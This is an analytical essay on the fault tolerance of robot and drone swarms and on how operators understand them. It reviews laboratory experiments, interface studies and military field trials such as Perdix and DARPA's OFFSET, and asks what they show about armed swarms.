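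The analysis covered six faults in a robot: failure of the motors, the radio, the collision sensors, the beacon sensor, the control system or the whole robot. Each fault was checked against five swarm tasks: staying together, maintaining a radio network, moving to the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the target. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

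Total failure did the least harm. A robot without power stops transmitting, and the others drive around it like any other obstacle. A robot with dead motors and a working radio is still part of the network, and the others follow rules that stop them from losing contact with it, so it holds the swarm in place. All six serious combinations of failure and task involve this effect. The failure is either dead motors or a control fault that leaves the robot standing or spinning on the spot, and the task is one of the three that require the swarm to move.

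The table counts kinds of fault, not how often they happen, so six combinations out of 30 does not mean a 20% risk. Winfield and Nembrini thought the motor drive was probably the least reliable part of the robot, so the anchoring fault may be one of the more common. They considered only faults affecting less than 5% of the swarm. They also expected little harm from control failures because the software had just three simple behaviours, and that reasoning does not carry over to drones that run image recognition.

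They then wrote down a formula for the swarm's reliability:

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

Here p₁ is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor, and p₆ is the chance that it dies completely. The first term is the probability that no robot is an anchor, and the second subtracts the probability that every robot is dead. With p₆ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.001, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots. At 100 robots, R falls to about 0.90.

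Winfield and Nembrini qualified this result because the formula assumes that one working robot is enough, whereas their swarm needs several. It does show, however, that dead robots are a reason for a bigger swarm and anchors are a reason for a smaller one. They still concluded that swarms could rightly be called robust, but thought that for safety-critical uses engineers would have to add something like an immune response that isolates half-broken members.

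### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that universities use for teaching. Each e-puck flashes an infrared signal so that the others can sense it, and steers away from robots that come too close. If it hasn't had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards its estimate of the middle of the group.

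The group has to reach a beacon, but each robot can sense only whether the beacon's light is falling on it, not the light's direction. Robots in the light keep slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots shaded by others. This difference makes the whole group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. Two or three robots can't do this, and in the experiments it took at least five, so the behaviour is emergent in the full sense.

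Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled robots on purpose, doing ten runs for each kind of failure. They measured the time from the failure until the last robot in the moving group got clear.

| What failed | Average time to get clear (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (time to pass the same spot without a slowdown) | 328 |
| One robot, completely | 387 |
| Two robots, completely | 453 |
| One robot, motors only | 879 |
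| Two robots, motors only | 1,279, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute, which may be due to chance given how much the runs varied. One robot with failed motors delayed it by about nine minutes, because it kept flashing and the others kept trying to stay near it. The swarm always broke free of one such robot, though occasionally a healthy robot stayed behind, circling it. Two such robots stopped the swarm permanently in four of ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots were left behind.

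Bjerknes and Winfield first calculated the swarm's reliability from the number of spare robots alone. They used a mean time between failures of eight hours, taken from records of 13 robots made by three manufacturers. If five of the ten robots are enough, the calculated reliability is above 0.99 after 100 minutes, when the swarm has travelled about 12 metres, and then falls rapidly.

For larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield also accounted for failed robots acting as anchors that hold the swarm back. A swarm's speed falls with the square root of the number of robots in this type of swarm, and its width grows by the same factor. On average it has to move half its own width to get clear of a failed robot, so the time this takes grows in direct proportion to the number of robots. If ten robots need 879 seconds, forty need 59 minutes. In that time, at one failure per robot every eight hours, an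 average of 4.6 of the 40 robots break down. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed from their trials that a swarm can cope with 10% of its members failing, which here means four. In their model, reliability is therefore only 0.5 for 40 robots, compared with about 0.9 for 20. If each robot lasted 24 hours between failures, the swarm could grow to 70 robots before its reliability fell to 0.9.

Nobody tested the swarm of 40, so the fall in reliability with size is a calculation from trials with ten robots. The calculation is pessimistic because it treats every breakdown as the worst kind. Bjerknes and Winfield admitted that the 10% limit might not hold for larger groups. Their main point still holds, because one swarm that isn't automatically robust is enough to refute the claim that all swarms are.

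They applied their conclusion to *team work*, where the result depends on robots interacting. In *parallel work*, any robot could finish the task alone, and more robots only make it faster. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has an example of parallel work, in which 96 robots collected training data for a shared learning system. One robot lost the link to a motion sensor in its base at 11:24 and was back at work at 11:37. The other robots were not waiting for it and carried on working.

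A swarm weapon can do parallel work or team work. Twenty drones that could each find and hit a truck alone are close to parallel work, so judging their robustness by counting spares is mostly fair. Scouts that find targets for other drones to strike are doing team work. Defenders who credit a swarm's performance to cooperation have a harder case to make, because cooperation also lets one half-broken drone slow down the rest.

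### A thousand Kilobots

The defenders' most impressive evidence comes from Harvard, where in 2014 Radhika Nagpal's group had 1,024 robots arrange themselves into shapes. The robots, called Kilobots, are about three centimetres wide. They shuffle along on vibrating legs and can't go far in a straight line. They communicate over about ten centimetres by bouncing infrared light off the table, and can tell how far away a neighbour is but not in which direction.

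Every robot had the same program and a picture of the shape. The team placed four robots by hand to mark where to start building. Robots on the outside of the crowd crept along its edge, setting off at random moments to prevent jams. A robot could calculate its position once it could measure its distance to three or more neighbours with known positions. It stopped when it was inside the shape and had reached the end of a layer.

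The full swarm formed two shapes, taking about 12 hours for each, and smaller groups made 11 further attempts. All 13 attempts succeeded without help. In ten of them, about 100 robots built the same rectangle with similar accuracy, though they packed together differently each time. Defenders of swarms describe this same pattern, in which the group's result is repeatable but the arrangement of individual robots is not. Thirteen is still a small number of attempts, and a swarm that failed one time in five would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

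Rare faults could halt the swarm despite its size and the team's mathematical proof that the method would form the shape. A robot with a stuck motor couldn't detect the fault, and it blocked the robots behind it. A robot that another had pushed out of place couldn't detect that it had moved, so it went on broadcasting its old position, and its neighbours used that wrong position to calculate their own.

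The team therefore had the robots watch each other. If the distance between two neighbours changed when it shouldn't, or failed to change when it should, a robot could restart its motors, signal the others to go round it, or recalculate where it was. Bjerknes and Winfield thought large swarms would need active measures like these against partial failure, and the experiment shows they can work with a thousand robots.

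### Robots with a lean

Trusilo's defender goes beyond robustness and claims that unpredictable individual drones can make the group better. Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023), in *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots*, come closest to laboratory support for this. They filmed Kilobots programmed to go straight and found that each had its own persistent tendency to veer left or right.

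Then they simulated 100 robots with leans of different strengths and had each search for a light 100 times. A robot kept going as long as the light got stronger and otherwise turned left or right with equal probability. Robots with a moderate lean to either side ended up closer to the light on average than the robot that drove perfectly straight. The advantage depended on the program. When robots always turned right, a lean to the right helped, while some real robots with a strong lean to the left wandered out of the area. In a second simulated task, covering as much ground as possible, the robot that drove straight did best.

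Each robot in these tests worked alone. Raoufi and colleagues left the effect on groups to future work, so the idea that diversity helps a swarm remains a plausible guess. Their result is also about robots that differ from each other, not robots that are unpredictable. If anything, a persistent lean makes a robot more predictable to someone who has measured it. When the researchers treated the leans as random noise common to all the robots, the simulated paths didn't match the real ones. Modelling each robot separately attributed less of the motion to chance.

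Keeping such a model up to date would be tedious, since one robot that drove fairly straight in its first run was veering left later in a series of eight. A drone that flies only one attack may never make a second run that could be used to update the model.

Another finding, that sensors vary from robot to robot, might matter more for weapons. Twelve Kilobots under the same lamp gave different brightness readings, so with the same threshold some would have reported "bright" and others "dark". This variation is a nuisance if the robots have to agree, but drones that don't all misread a picture in the same way are less likely to fail together from the same cause. However, light sensors vary in very different ways from image classifiers, and nobody has used the Kilobots to test whether variation makes shared failures less likely.

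### Members that send false reports

A robot can also hold its group back by misinforming it. Roboticists call a member *Byzantine* if it deviates from its specification, whether because it is faulty or because an enemy has taken it over. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that wander over a floor of black and white tiles and must agree on the share of white tiles (25%). The robots store their reports on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can alter.

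Spare robots helped in a larger arena, as long as they were honest. Adding them to an initial group of 12, up to a total of 30, brought the error close to zero. It also diluted the influence of false reports when a third of the original group was sending them.

An older defence ignored any report more than ten percentage points from the group's current average. It worked when robots that always reported 0% joined a healthy swarm one at a time, but it failed against robots that always reported nine points below the current average. Each of their reports passed the filter and pulled the average down a little further.

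The filter could even preserve the error by rejecting accurate reports. When half of an eight-robot swarm reported zero from the start, the average dropped so far that the filter threw out reports from robots that joined later and reported their true readings.

The subtler robots exploited a threshold in code that every member could read. Transparency made this possible, so Zakir and colleagues hid part of the process. In their scheme, each robot lists suspects by criteria that the others can't see, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. The rule for counting votes stays public. An investigator could later see which robots voted to expel which, but would need each robot's private log to find out why.

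A newcomer gets a vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid reports. In one experiment, two more false reporters joined a swarm of 12 honest robots each time it expelled a robot. When one valid report was enough to earn a vote, the false reporters voted out the honest robots and made up as much as 100% of the swarm. When ten were required, false reporters still made up as much as 80%, but the honest robots kept control of the voting. In the last 15 minutes, when no more false reporters arrived, the honest robots reduced the false reporters' share to less than a third.

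The swarm also expelled honest robots. The white tiles lay in clusters, so an honest robot that had wandered through an unusual corner gave an unusual report. If only one drone had a clear view of a bus, its report would also differ from its neighbours' reports, and a swarm that treats disagreement as a sign of a fault might exclude that drone even though it was right.

These figures come from ten simulated runs per setting. Zakir and colleagues did one run with real robots for each of four settings, starting with eight robots on one square metre of floor. The number of robots fell in roughly the same way as in the simulations.

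### Finding the faulty robot

Removing a bad member requires knowing which one it is. *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, an early attempt from the Brussels laboratory IRIDIA, has robots flash their lights in time with their neighbours, as some fireflies do, so that a robot that has stopped working stands out. This method finds robots that have failed completely, which do the least damage, but it would presumably miss one whose motors have failed while its lights still work.

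*Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) examines hardware that wears out gradually, in swarms of up to 20 robots. It distinguishes detecting a fault, which may establish only that something is wrong somewhere in the swarm, from diagnosing it, which identifies the robot and the sensor or motor at fault. Someone investigating the strike on the bus would need a diagnosis.

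Faults that come and go are harder still. A satellite-navigation signal may drop out among buildings and return before anyone checks, but by then the error has spread to other robots. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, knew of no earlier method for detecting and repairing such faults in swarms. In their simulations, a leader moves and the other robots hold formation around it, using position data passed down a hierarchy. Each follower also prepares a backup communication route to the leader through different robots. When the data from the two routes differ by more than noise would explain, the follower switches to the backup until the fault has passed.

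The researchers tested this protection on 200 simulated robots with a 10% fault probability each second. Without it, almost the whole formation broke down within 25 seconds; with it, nearly every robot kept its place. They then raised the probability to 35% for 20 seconds. The protected swarm declined gradually, but about half of its robots had permanently lost the formation by the end of those 20 seconds, and somewhat more than 30 were still in formation when the 100-second trial ended.

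The method was worst at catching rare faults. In tests with 20 robots and one faulty source of data, it caught about 22% of faults when they had a 1% probability and about 90% when they had a 50% probability. It may therefore miss the rare error that sends a drone towards the wrong target.

It also gives up some decentralisation. Oğuz and colleagues used a hierarchy because intermittent faults are hard to spot in a network whose links keep changing. Any robot can in principle become the leader, but the simulations assumed that the leader never fails and that at least one route to it is free of faults. Even so, a checker with all the data in one place was 10 to 30% more accurate when faults were very rare or noise was heavy. Relying less on a central point that an enemy could destroy seems to make it harder to find out which member of a swarm is wrong.

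Other recent work still tests mainly how swarms cope with losing robots. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* tests foraging, navigation and rescue with some of the robots disabled. In the rescue task, the remaining robots redistributed the work. The paper describes these tests as representative, not as a guarantee for the worst case. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* proposes ten questions that designers of a safe swarm should be able to answer, because few researchers have tried to assess swarm safety systematically.

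### Simulated and real swarms

Much of the newer evidence comes from simulation. In *Autonomous robots* (2014), a Harvard press release about the Kilobots, Nagpal says that "a simulation can only go so far", because physical interactions and differences between real robots matter.

Her group's experiments produced effects that idealised models don't predict. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots. Robots that brushed against the waiting crowd pushed others out of line, creating sharp corners that caused more collisions. Small errors by individual robots added up and visibly warped the finished shapes.

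Rare faults are another part of the gap between simulation and reality. Suppose a motor jams on average once in 1,000 hours. Ten robots running for 12 hours will usually finish without a jam, so a programmer who has watched only those ten may leave jams out of the simulator. A thousand robots will have about 12 jams in the same time. The simulation is then least realistic for the large swarms that are too expensive to test any other way.

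Real robots also fall out of sync. Raoufi and colleagues programmed 49 Kilobots to switch their lights between red and blue at the same time, each using its own clock. The robots began in sync, but tiny differences between the clocks added up until, at one point, half the robots were red and half were blue. A simulator that gives every robot the same clock would not show this drift.

### What tabletop robots can say about weapons

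Some of these results should carry over to drones because they depend more on logic than on hardware. One member that sends bad messages can disrupt any swarm whose members rely on each other's messages. The Kilobots' rectangles show that a group can produce a repeatable result even though the positions of individual robots vary, and that doesn't depend on the robots being small or slow.

The particular faults may not carry over to drones. A quadcopter whose motors fail will crash, and it won't hold the others in place unless its radio keeps transmitting from the ground. The airborne counterpart of the stranded e-puck is a drone that keeps flying and gives the others wrong information. In the search from the opening section, that would be the drone whose navigation is off by one cell. In a swarm like the Hunter 2-S, it might be a drone that signals it will attack the second truck but never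 dives, so the others leave the truck alone.

The laboratory figures for reliability and repair don't apply to combat. The e-pucks needed about 15 minutes to get away from one anchor, and Zakir's robots checked for suspects about every eight minutes. An attack may be over before the first check. Drones also face wind, vibration and distance, which tabletop experiments leave out, and opponents who can choose when to cause a fault and what kind. An enemy who knows that a swarm can lose drones with little harm has good reason to jam or deceive the drones instead of shooting them down.

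These robots also could not hurt anyone. The researchers counted a run as a success if the group reached the beacon, filled the shape or correctly judged the share of white tiles, and a robot that strayed at most made the group slower or less accurate. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether a swarm will complete its mission, but hardly any about what else it might hit.

The laboratory results suggest what to ask a manufacturer. A demonstration in which a swarm finishes its task after losing a fifth of its drones tests the kind of failure that laboratory swarms handled best. A harder trial would keep those drones in the air with working radios but false position data, and record how many targets the swarm still hits and what it hits by mistake.

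## What operators understand, and what an explanation of a swarm can contain

A swarm's supervisor usually sees it only on a screen, so position reports, logs and forecasts help only if the supervisor can understand them in time. Experiments with operators have mostly tested whether information is usable, not whether the explanations people find helpful are true.

### What an explanation can contain

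The operator of the twenty search drones might ask why drone 7 went south. To answer, the software needs drone 7's map, the positions of its neighbours, its rules and its random draws. If the link to drone 7 fails, the screen may keep showing the last reason it received, for a move the drone made a minute ago. A reason can also explain accurately why the drone moved and still be wrong about the land, as on drone 7's third move, when its map was out of date.

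An operator with twenty drones may prefer a summary, such as how many are flying or how many agree. This requires regular reports from all of them. Suppose the drones vote on whether an object is a truck, and the operator's station receives 16 votes, 14 of them yes. The screen could show 88% agreement, but the true figure for the swarm could be anywhere from 70% (14 of 20) to 90% (18 of 20). The four missing drones may also not be typical of the swarm. If a jammer beside the object has cut them off, they are probably the ones with the closest view. Displaying "14 yes, 2 no, 4 unknown" would be better than displaying a percentage.

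A forecast shows the operator what the group will probably do next. The software might simulate the rest of the search 1,000 times from the drones' current positions and report that 90% of the runs finish in 27 to 34 minutes. It needs a model of the wind, the radio links and any enemy, as well as up-to-date position reports. If the reports are 30 seconds old and the drones fly at 20 metres a second, each drone could be up to 600 metres from where the simulation puts it. Software that treats old positions as current will give too narrow a range. Operators can check such forecasts over many flights in similar conditions, since about nine results in ten should fall inside a 90% range.

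Operators may also ask why the drones searched one field and not another. The answer has to cover the options the drones rejected as well as those they chose. For a whole group, this usually means replaying the search with one thing changed and comparing the results. The replay can mislead if it uses the operator's map instead of the drones' own maps. Suppose the operator knows that smoke covers the neglected field, but the drones stayed away because a false report had marked it as searched. A replay using the operator's map could wrongly suggest that they were avoiding the smoke.

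After the flight, investigators can reconstruct events from the logs of all the drones if their clocks agree. Suppose drone 7 wrongly labels a bus as a truck, and drone 5 copies the label one second later. If drone 7's clock is two seconds ahead, the logs will show drone 5 making the mistake first. Reconstruction is even harder when logs are lost with the drones that hit something.

### What swarm experts ask

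For *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023), Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn sent an online questionnaire to two research mailing lists, asking specialists what they would want a swarm to explain. They kept the answers of 26 people with at least a year's experience in swarm robotics. Most were researchers or doctoral students, and about a quarter worked in industry.

The participants read about a drone swarm looking for survivors after a hurricane. In one mishap the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search area, and in another it failed to find all the casualties. The participants suggested explanations for each and wrote down the questions they would ask to find the cause. The researchers sorted the responses into six subjects and counted how often each came up.

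| Subject | Explanations | Questions | What a participant might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualty? |
| Route | 22 | 14 | Why this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurately do the robots exchange information? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What can the sensors not detect? |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 | Why did this group of robots get this task? |
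| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the number of robots? |

Agreement among the robots came first on both counts. Participants wanted to know which view was dominant, how many robots shared it and whether support was shifting. Answering these questions about the group means tallying what individual robots reported, so a swarm has to keep data from each robot even if its operator only ever sees totals. Participants also asked for contrasts and for "what if" answers, such as what would happen if two groups of robots swapped tasks.

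The counts show what came to the participants' minds but don't measure what would help. The participants were roboticists answering a questionnaire about a rescue, and a military commander or a war-crimes investigator might consider the sensors' limits much more important than the route.

They also expected explanations to cause problems. One pointed out that reading an explanation in an emergency could distract the operator and delay a reaction. Others worried about size, and one thought irrelevant information would grow exponentially with the number of robots. Nobody measured that growth, but even proportional growth would be too much for a reader. If each of 100 drones sends one sentence a minute and each sentence takes three seconds to read, reading one minute's explanations takes five minutes.

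The participants, who build these systems, said that limited bandwidth and large swarms make it hard to produce explanations that are complete and match the swarm's actual state. One suggested hiding any that don't match. Another wanted the software to measure how sound an explanation is before showing it. But if doubtful information is hidden, an operator can take an empty panel to mean that the swarm is quiet. Showing the information with its age would avoid this, though it would also give the operator one more thing to read.

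### Every robot or the whole group

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on whether detail about individual machines helps operators. It compared two displays for the same task. An operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones over about two square kilometres of city. Each group had to find the most valuable site within 500 metres, move there, and then repeat the search and move from its new position. A group committed to a site once 30% of its drones favoured it. The operator could urge a group to investigate a site, tell it to abandon one, or order it to decide.

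One display showed all 800 drones as moving dots, coloured by what each was doing. The other replaced the individual drones with a single icon for each group, whose four quarters grew brighter as more drones entered the corresponding state. Each site also had an icon, which showed its value and its support. Both displays had pop-up windows with further figures.

During the task, the researchers asked participants 12 questions about the situation. Some were about what was happening at the time ("What collectives are investigating Target 3?"), some about what it meant, such as which group had majority support for a site, and some about what would happen soon, such as whether support for a site would fall. The results below are averages for 28 people with each display.

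| Measure | Every drone shown | Groups shown |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 questions, answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Questions about the present | 59% | 92% |
| Questions about its meaning | 72% | 88% |
| Questions about the near future | 65% | 90% |
| Decisions for the best site | 75% | 88% |
| Same decisions in simulation, without an operator | 74% | 75% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

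Awareness was much higher among people who used the group display than among those who used the display that showed every drone. If each user of one display is paired with each user of the other, the group-display user scored higher in about 90% of pairs, counting ties as half. People who could see every drone barely improved the quality of the decisions. Their groups found the best site 75% of the time, compared with 74% for drones left to themselves, though their groups decided about half a minute sooner.

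The scores on questions about the near future are the most relevant to predictability. Someone guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so 65% is a poor result, while 90% suggests that people can foresee how a swarm's support for a site will shift without following any of its members. But each person answered only three of these questions.

The comparison also has a serious weakness. Roundtree and colleagues drew on two separate experiments, one at Oregon State University with the individual display and one at Vanderbilt University with the group display. The software and monitors differed, and participants were not randomly assigned to a display, so some of the gap may come from the people or the equipment.

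The group display also did worse on some measures. Its users reported higher mental demand (24 against 19 on a scale of up to about 33), although their overall workload was somewhat lower. They kept more pop-up windows open. They also told groups to abandon the best site more often (44% of the time against 32%), though this difference may be due to chance. Roundtree and colleagues had predicted that the group display would help people justify their actions accurately, but their data did not support this. They suggest that the moving dots let people see behaviour emerge, which the icons could not show.

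Earlier experiments that Roundtree and colleagues review gave mixed results. Abstract displays did worse than individual ones when operators had to send a swarm somewhere while avoiding something else, but as well or better when the radio link's capacity varied. In another experiment, operators controlling a swarm through a delayed link did as well as those with no delay when the display showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later. Detail about individual robots was useful here because it showed their future positions as well as their current ones. According to Naiseh and colleagues, a study with 100 participants found that whether people preferred a heatmap or individual points depended on the task.

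Showing every drone may fail because of how people track movement. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* reports that people can follow about three to five moving objects at once. They see larger groups as a whole and can quickly judge a group's average motion and centre. An operator looking at twenty dots is therefore already watching the macro level, but with more clutter.

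The same article summarises an experiment by the US Army's Soldier Center and Tufts University on how well people track small swarms. Twenty-four participants followed a cluster of triangles across a screen while the researchers recorded their eye movements and clicks. The triangles moved either in lockstep or behind a leader, along a straight, curved or wavy path. The summary gives no figures for the effect of formation or path. Even excellent tracking would prove little about the swarms in this dispute, because the triangles lacked the decentralised coordination that makes those swarms hard to predict.

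This evidence suggests that showing the operator every drone's reasons, as some critics want, would probably make the operator worse at noticing what the group is doing. But an average can hide the one drone that matters. On Roundtree's icons, a single mistaken drone out of 200 changes the share in any state by half a percentage point, and no operator would see the difference in brightness. The participants were choosing sites, and nothing in the task corresponded to a drone about to dive at a bus. A display for an armed swarm needs to show the group as a whole, but also show a drone individually when it commits to a target, loses contact or contradicts its neighbours.

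The abandoned sites suggest that high awareness doesn't always lead to good decisions, so experimenters have to measure both. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for doing so. In its user study, operators used a tablet to guide a robotic swarm towards a single target and mark hazardous cells that the swarm did not know about. The operators therefore had information that the robots lacked, which was not the case in the site-choosing task. A responsible operator is often in this position, and has to understand the swarm well enough to see what it doesn't know.

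### When the swarm grows or shrinks

An armed swarm loses members as it operates and may gain reinforcements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026). They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of a simulated flock of drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then reported its colour. A guess would be right one time in four. They also rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

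Sixteen participants saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw flocks of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. Small changes had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. After a small increase, people rated the workload the same as or lower than when the flock had been that size all along. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if the effort of the previous clip had carried over. An operator who has just lost two of twenty drones may therefore not find the work any easier.

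When the flock grew or shrank by eight drones, the carry-over in workload disappeared and accuracy began to shift. People were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Several said they felt stressed or panicked when many more drones appeared.

Hunt and colleagues interpret the disappearance as a mental reset, in which a large change shocks people out of the effects of the previous clip. This may be right, but they proposed it only after finding that workload stayed closer to its usual level after larger jumps, the opposite of what they had predicted. They also report averages with error bars but no significance tests. Their suggestion that designers could use large changes to "shock" an operator out of leftover strain therefore seems premature, particularly for someone who supervises weapons.

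The task also measures a skill that operators rarely need. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can flag a missing drone, and that in practice people would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. *From One to Many* (2024) describes an experiment closer to that work. Participants sat beside a small arena and used a single button to keep real robots from leaving it. The number of moving robots ranged from 1 to 15, and trials lasted one, three or five minutes, long enough, unlike a seven-second clip, for attention to wander.

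The number of machines matters less when the operator treats the swarm as one thing. In *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017), online volunteers steered between 1 and 500 simulated particles to push a large hexagon through an S-shaped maze, with the same total force however many particles they had. Volunteers were fastest with about 130 particles, and their times rose only gradually from 50 to 500. The researchers had wrongly expected more particles to make the task faster. They recorded times only for successful trials, so the results leave out anyone who gave up. Still, some volunteers succeeded with 500 particles, too many for anyone to follow individually, so the task did not require tracking each one.

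The number of drones one person can supervise depends on what that person is responsible for. Hunt and colleagues cite research that found no universal limit, because the number varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. An operator can move hundreds of drones to a place as a group, but may struggle to vouch for each drone's choice of target with even a handful.

### Fewer explanations

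If operators can't read everything, software can choose what to show them. Naiseh and colleagues cite research by Yazan Mualla's group as evidence that people prefer filtered explanations, and trust and understand a swarm more when they get them. The group's experiment is less decisive than the citation suggests.

In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues had 27 students watch a simulation of drones delivering parcels. The drones ran into problems such as low batteries and damaged or overweight parcels, and the last scene had ten drones at once. Eleven students saw no explanations. Eight saw every message the drones produced, such as a report that a parcel was damaged and the drone could not deliver it. The other eight saw only messages above a set priority.

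Students who saw explanations of some kind rated their own understanding higher than those who saw none, with medians of 4 and 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. When asked whether watching once was enough to understand the simulation, students with explanations gave a median of 4, and those without gave 2. On both questions, if one student is taken from each group, the student with explanations gave the higher rating in about three-quarters of pairs.

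The evidence for filtering is weaker. When Mualla and colleagues compared full with filtered explanations on the question about watching once, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a real benefit, and it could also show a false one by chance. The students watched the drones but did not have to steer them. A person who rates an explanation highly may also still be unable to predict what the drones will do next.

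For a weapon, the filter's design is a bigger problem than the number of students. Each drone gave its own message a priority, and an assistant program passed on those above the threshold. A drone can mark a message as urgent when it detects a damaged parcel, but one that misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier detects nothing unusual. It would send a routine message, and the filter could remove the report the operator needed. An armed swarm would need a filter that ranks messages by what could happen next and passes on any report that precedes a strike, regardless of the drone's confidence score.

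### When a satisfying explanation is wrong

Naiseh's experts showed how easy it is to produce a plausible explanation. Asked why the swarm had stopped, one said that the drones were charging their batteries as planned. Another thought that the swarm had probably not stopped but was avoiding obstacles, and a third that some drones were slow and the others were waiting for them. Any of these explanations might satisfy an operator with no other information, but only data from the drones could show which, if any, was true.

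Data from the drones may not be enough either, because the drones can misinterpret what they detect. For *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed novices and experienced drone operators videos of about 90 seconds in which drones changed their behaviour and the interface displayed the reason. In one, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. In two others, one of a pair of drones failed to recognise an event correctly. The displayed explanation always matched the conclusion of the drone's software, whether or not that conclusion was true.

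If a drone mistakes something else for a person, "tracking a person" still correctly tells an engineer why the drone turned, but it would mislead an operator who took it to mean that a person was there. To check the label, the operator needs to see the drone's picture next to it, and preferably a second source such as another drone's view. When links fail, the operator usually loses the picture before the label, because a picture needs far more bandwidth.

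Naiseh and colleagues refer to earlier experiments in which operators who acted on outdated information about a swarm made mistakes that accumulated. An operator who corrects a drone that has already corrected itself creates a new error, and also sees the result late. Roundtree and colleagues add that a swarm needs time to settle after a command, so an operator who can't tell that it is still settling may interrupt it.

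Researchers can't tell from trust ratings alone whether people have been misled. Mualla and colleagues mention research in which people trusted remote robots less than robots beside them. A maker might reasonably want explanations that close this gap, but higher trust is an improvement only when the swarm deserves it. *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes more useful measures. Fifty online participants watched videos of a drone swarm, decided whether a fault had occurred, picked out the robots that were moving wrongly, and rated their trust in the swarm and in particular robots. With both the fault judgments and the trust ratings, researchers can check whether people lose trust in the robots that are actually faulty, and whether one faulty robot makes them distrust the healthy ones.

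Language models make it easier to mistake a satisfying explanation for a correct one. A model could turn the logs of a hundred drones into a short paragraph and answer an operator's follow-up questions, which would meet the experts' wish for summaries. But it could write an equally fluent paragraph with a third of the logs missing. A good test would therefore include some logs for which the true cause is known and some for which it can't be known, and would count how often the model flags the second kind. Each sentence in the paragraph should also cite the records it is based on, so that an investigator can check it.

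An operator needs time to use even a correct explanation. If twenty drones dive within ten seconds, and the operator needs five seconds to compare a drone's label with its picture, the operator can check only two. For the other eighteen, the last real human decision was to launch or to let the attack continue, and a better screen would not change that. A commander can answer for those eighteen only on the basis of what was known before launch, so the understandable interfaces that the Geneva draft recommends would have to show the swarm's limits and error rates by then.

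## What field trials have measured

A commander who wants to know a swarm's error rates before launch needs trials outdoors, in bad weather and against people trying to stop the swarm. Armed forces have flown swarms in public demonstrations for ten years. How much a trial adds to the dispute depends on whether the testers measured how often the whole swarm succeeded, measured this under jamming or attack, logged and explained what individual robots did, and compared the swarm with another way of doing the job.

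### A hundred Perdix drones

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Each drone weighed 290 grams and could fly for a little over 20 minutes. The *Perdix Fact Sheet* from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which ran the project, credits the swarm with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing". According to International Business Times' *Military Drones*, the official video shows the drones hovering over a target three times and then forming a circle 100 metres wide.

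Neither the fact sheet nor the press release from the US Department of Defense gives the number of drones that survived ejection, reached the targets or were still flying at the end. The press release makes one claim about reliability, which is that the drones' commercial hardware components withstood ejection at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius, with large shocks.

According to the fact sheet, operators "can predict the swarm's behavior" because they call a "play", such as watching a field, and the drones can't change it. The drones only work out how to carry it out. The defenders make essentially the same argument, and it is true of what the swarm will attempt. To predict what the swarm will achieve, an operator also needs to know how often the play works, and the office published no such figure.

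### Two swarms in a mock town

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) held its final exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell. Two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, sent small drones and ground robots into a mock town to find and secure high-value targets.

Both swarms depended on central software, although each machine planned its own route. Raytheon's had a dispatcher program that passed on the operator's orders and could choose which machines to send. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the Northrop team's paper, states that if one program failed, nobody could command the swarm. Neither was fully decentralised, unlike the swarms that the dispute is about.

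The targets were 1,901 printed square patterns that cameras read easily. A pattern could stand for a hostile fighter, a bomb or a non-combatant, and some had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralise" a robot that came too close. The exercise was a demanding test of navigation and search, but the robots read labels and did not have to tell real fighters from non-combatants. It therefore provides no evidence on how often an armed swarm would misidentify its targets.

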